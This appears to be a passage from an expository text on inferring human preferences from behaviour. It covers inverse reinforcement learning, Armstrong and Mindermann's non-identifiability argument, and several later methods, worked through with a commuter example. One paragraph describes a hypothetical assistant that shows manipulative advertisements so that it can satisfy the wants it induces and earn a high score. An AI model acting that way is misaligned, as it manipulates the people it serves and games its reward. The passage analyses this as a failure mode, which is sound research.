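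Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. If the measure also counts computing time, the planner that ignores the reward does as well as before, and the other two absurd pairs do so under an extra assumption about how planners read rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward still allows at least one of the three. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out all three, but using one of them in some states and another elsewhere can produce new absurd pairs.

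### Whether the sensible explanation could be the simplest

The proof shows that the absurd explanations are within a few bits of the simplest one, but Occam's razor could still work if the sensible explanation were the simplest of all. Explanations of "similar complexity" can differ greatly in probability, because each extra bit halves an explanation's probability under the standard simplicity prior. If the sensible explanation were 50 bits simpler than a rival, it would be about 10¹⁵ times as probable.

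The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a sensible planner and reward are considerably more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and give three reasons for it. First, human biases are numerous and detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of such effects and explain why this one seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any account contains choices that the policy alone does not determine. Third, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates wants from mistakes.

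The sensible explanation may still be the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour, even if it is very complex, because that behaviour is complex too. Similarly, a "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe fits all the evidence, but physicists do not give up on simple laws, because the shortest description of those events probably uses the real laws. If the shortest description of the commuter's behaviour uses his wish to save time and his poor memory for bicycles, the absurd explanations have to contain that description and add something to it.

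Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer to this is that a sensible pair specifies the regret of every choice as well as the behaviour. The regret is 0.5 each time the commuter takes the taxi, whereas in the absurd pairs it is the same for every choice. Unless some short calculation can recover the regrets from the policy, a program that produces both the policy and the regrets must be longer than one that produces the policy alone. But this assumes part of what it has to prove, because if the commuter's brain does compute his actions from a reward, the shortest program for his policy already contains the reward and the planner, and the regrets can be calculated from them.

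The answer therefore depends partly on psychology. Occam's razor is most likely to work if the brain has one part that works like a reward and another that works like a planner. Models of habit, temptation and limited attention suggest a less clean division. In Peysakhovich's model, for example, a fast process favours eating the doughnut and a slow one favours abstaining. The simplest account of a person might include both processes, and somebody would still have to decide which one an assistant should serve. The conjecture is therefore plausible, at least for people whose motives conflict, but unproved.

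### Better predictions and more experiments

Better prediction alone would not solve the problem the theorem identifies. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments and presented in 2025, predicts people's choices in many such experiments. A perfect version would give an observer the person's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer has. The observer could use it to predict what the commuter would do if his office put a row of bicycles by the door, but that prediction would be another entry in Christiano's table.

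Experiments such as the office screen with real taxi times are meant to correct a mistake without changing the reward. To use them to tell mistakes from preferences, the observer has to assume that the screen changed what the commuter believes and not what he wants. His choices alone fit equally well with a commuter who stops liking taxis whenever the screen is on. Nearly everyone would rightly reject that explanation, but they would be relying on an assumption about people and screens that the record of his choices does not contain.

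The assumption is less obvious when an assistant can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that shows someone manipulative advertisements. Suppose the commuter takes taxis after seeing them. He may be acting rationally on a new liking for taxis, or the advertisements may have made him act against an unchanged wish to save time. An assistant that assumes the new liking is real can earn a high score by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy. Even if it thinks the liking is probably not real, it may still show the advertisements if the possible reward is large enough.

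People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These are called normative assumptions because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest ones, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer rewards.

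Weak assumptions can exclude some rewards. If the observer assumes only that the commuter never picks the worst alternative, one taxi ride rules out every reward under which the taxi is worst, including the third absurd explanation. The ride does not help him choose between rewards A and B, because the taxi is not the worst way home under either. He needs a stronger assumption to do that, and researchers have tried several.

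### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself. They used a differentiable planner, a neural network that takes a task and a reward and returns a policy. Its output changes smoothly with its settings and with the reward, so the observer can adjust either step by step until the predicted actions match the observed ones. Nothing in the network specifies which biases the person has.

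The observer needs one of two extra assumptions to get around the ambiguity. One is that he knows the reward in some of the tasks.

1. Watch the person do tasks with known rewards, and train the network to predict the actions.
2. Keep the network fixed.
3. Watch the person do a task with an unknown reward, and search for the reward that makes the network's predictions match.

Reddy and colleagues used the same order of steps to learn people's false beliefs, but they specified the kind of error in advance. With either method, the observer must assume that people plan the same way in both sets of tasks.

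When an experimenter asks him to hurry home, the commuter who misjudges the traffic takes the taxi on 59 per cent of days. Suppose he takes it on 80 per cent of days when he chooses freely. An observer who has learned from the experiment infers that the commuter likes taxis enough to make up for 5 minutes of travel, while an observer who assumes the commuter knows the real travel times infers 12 minutes.

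In the other version, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to noisily rational. The observer first trains the network to plan like a noisily rational person, then adjusts it and the rewards together to fit the real behaviour. The starting point matters because many combinations of planner and reward fit the behaviour equally well, and adjusting in small steps tends to reach one near the start.

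That version cannot correct a mistake that noisy rationality already explains. For example, the commuter's misjudgement of the traffic looks exactly like a liking for taxis, so the observer has no prediction error with which to improve the network. He can discover the mistake only if, in some other task, it causes behaviour that a noisily rational planner could not produce with any of the rewards he allows.

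Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better reward inference than assuming the wrong bias. But the observer lost much more by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that approximates one. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine flexible learning with what is already known about human biases. The loss from approximation reflects the networks of 2019, and more accurate networks might reduce it, but they would still need known rewards or near-rational people to begin with.

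### Watching someone who is still learning

Another possible assumption is that people improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who watches a person learn a task but does not see the person's rewards. In the weaker version of their assumption, the observer knows nothing about how the person learns except that average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

This is enough to find good actions. Suppose each choice is worth between 0 and 1, and a newcomer to the commuter's town loses 100 units over 10,000 evenings while learning the best way home. Each evening, the observer recommends whatever the newcomer did the evening before. The recommendations repeat the newcomer's mistakes one day late, so they lose at most the same 100 units, plus up to 1 for the first evening, when the observer has to guess. When there are several states, the observer recommends the newcomer's last action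 in the current state, and the recommendations lose at most 100 units plus 1 per state.

The observer still cannot recover the whole reward. Suppose the newcomer cycles every evening from the first. He has no regret if cycling is worth 1 and the other two ways home 0, or if all three are worth the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use such a case to prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the inferred reward shrinks to zero. If the newcomer's bicycle has a puncture, the observer does not know whether to suggest a taxi or a walk.

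With a stronger assumption, the observer can recover the reward. The person must follow Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model of Boltzmann choice with improving estimates, and the observer must know β. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each action and runs the Boltzmann rule backwards:

estimated R(a) − estimated R(b) = (1/β) × log(times a chosen / times b chosen)

Suppose the newcomer has β = 2 and believes for his first 25 evenings that the taxi takes 8 minutes instead of 15. After 100 evenings, an observer using the expected frequencies would infer that the taxi is worth 3.1 minutes less than the bicycle, when the real difference is 5. After 1,000 evenings, the inferred difference is 4.8 minutes, because the early mistakes make up a smaller share of the record. If the newcomer's total error grows as the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error also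 shrinks towards zero, at nearly the same rate.

Rare actions slow this down. If the newcomer cycles 72 times, takes 27 taxis and walks once, the formula puts walking 16.5 minutes behind the taxi. With 26 taxi rides and two walks, the gap falls to 12.8 minutes. The error bound therefore divides by the probability of the rarest action, and it applies only once the person has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the observer can also be sure of finding a Boltzmann learner's best action, or of matching the learner's choice probabilities, and offer only conjectures about the rates.

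Both assumptions exclude the mistakes that are hardest to correct. A commuter who never thinks of his bicycle loses 0.5 units every evening, or 5,000 over 10,000 evenings, so his average regret never shrinks. An observer who assumes that it does will conclude that the commuter has settled on what he wants. The assumption of shrinking regret suits people who get clear feedback on all their alternatives better than people who have stopped looking for alternatives.

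### Stating how wrong people can be

An observer can also avoid describing how people choose and assume only a limit on how much they lose. In Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the observer watches several demonstrators and has an upper bound ε on each one's regret. The method keeps every reward that satisfies

best possible average reward − demonstrator's average reward ≤ ε

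for all the demonstrators at once. The demonstrator's average is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the share of time spent on that action in that state, with later steps discounted. This makes it linear in the unknown rewards. The best possible average is not linear, but the observer can replace it with an extra unknown number for each state, v(s), and require that

v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state)

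for every action. All the conditions are then linear, and standard software can search the set of rewards that satisfy them. To fix the scale, the rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1.

A colleague of the commuter, who also cares only about time, cycles on four days in five and takes a taxi on the fifth. The observer has a bound of 0.03 on the colleague's regret. If the taxi were better than the bicycle, the colleague would lose the difference on four days in five, so the taxi can be better by at most 0.03 / 0.8 = 0.0375. Similarly, the bicycle can be better by at most 0.03 / 0.2 = 0.15. These limits exclude many rewards, including one that gives value only to taxis, but a reward of 1/3 for each of the three ways home still satisfies every condition. An indifferent person has no regret whatever she does, so no bound on regret can rule out that the demonstrators are indifferent.

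Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the demonstrators do much better than some baseline, such as acting at random. Among the remaining rewards, they choose the one that maximises the gap between the demonstrators and the baseline. For the colleague, this gives rewards of 0.575 for the bicycle, 0.425 for the taxi and 0 for walking. These rewards put the taxi 26 per cent of the way from the best alternative to the worst, compared with 25 per cent by real travel times.

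The close match depends on the bound. With a bound of 0.01, which is too strict for her real regret of about 0.029, the same calculation puts the taxi 10 per cent of the way down, compared with 67 per cent for a looser bound of 0.1. The result therefore depends on the bound as it depends on β under the Boltzmann rule. The bound may also be hard to obtain, because it measures how much the demonstrator loses under a reward that the observer does not yet know. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

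If the bounds are correct, each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that the set can approach the rewards under which the truly optimal policy is best, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that some of the bounds are nearly exact. A demonstrator excludes few rewards if she loses much less than her bound allows.

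The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew just one portal and otherwise walked. The score for an inferred reward was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under that reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method kept treating the common detours as preferences.

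A second test used a small language model that scored solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of five artificial demonstrators used one calculation tool correctly and made errors with the other four. With all five, the learned scores ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

In both tests the demonstrators had different gaps in their knowledge, so somebody always knew what the others had missed. This does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. If all the commuter's colleagues overlook their bicycles and take taxis every day, a generous bound still keeps the true reward among the candidates. But the rule for choosing among them then selects the reward that assigns 1 to taking the taxi and 0 to everything else, which is the second absurd explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's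 list.

### Evidence from inside the head and from what people say

Two people who want opposite things can behave identically but reach their decisions differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks, from his confidence, that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when they are high or when they are low. They would still have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. With a human Alice, they would have to find out what the signals in her brain represent.

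Asking the commuter is easier. He might say, "I forgot I had a bicycle", which is what the observer needs to know. But his remarks are part of his policy, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce them too. They become evidence once the observer assumes that people who admit to a mistake have usually made one.

Even a rough version of this assumption helps. The observer who initially gave a one in ten chance that the commuter never considers cycling was 78 per cent sure after five rides that he liked taxis. If people who forgot their bicycles are 25 times as likely to make that remark as people who did not, hearing it once lowers the probability that he likes taxis to 57 per cent. The remark also raises the probability that he forgot his bicycle from about a half to 96 per cent, so the assistant should mention it.

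However, people do not always judge their own mistakes reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people partly overlook their own biases, and that even the order of questions can change how they describe their values. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, which they also cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. An observer who asked those participants about their mistakes before and after they read the argument would have recorded different mistakes for the same choices.
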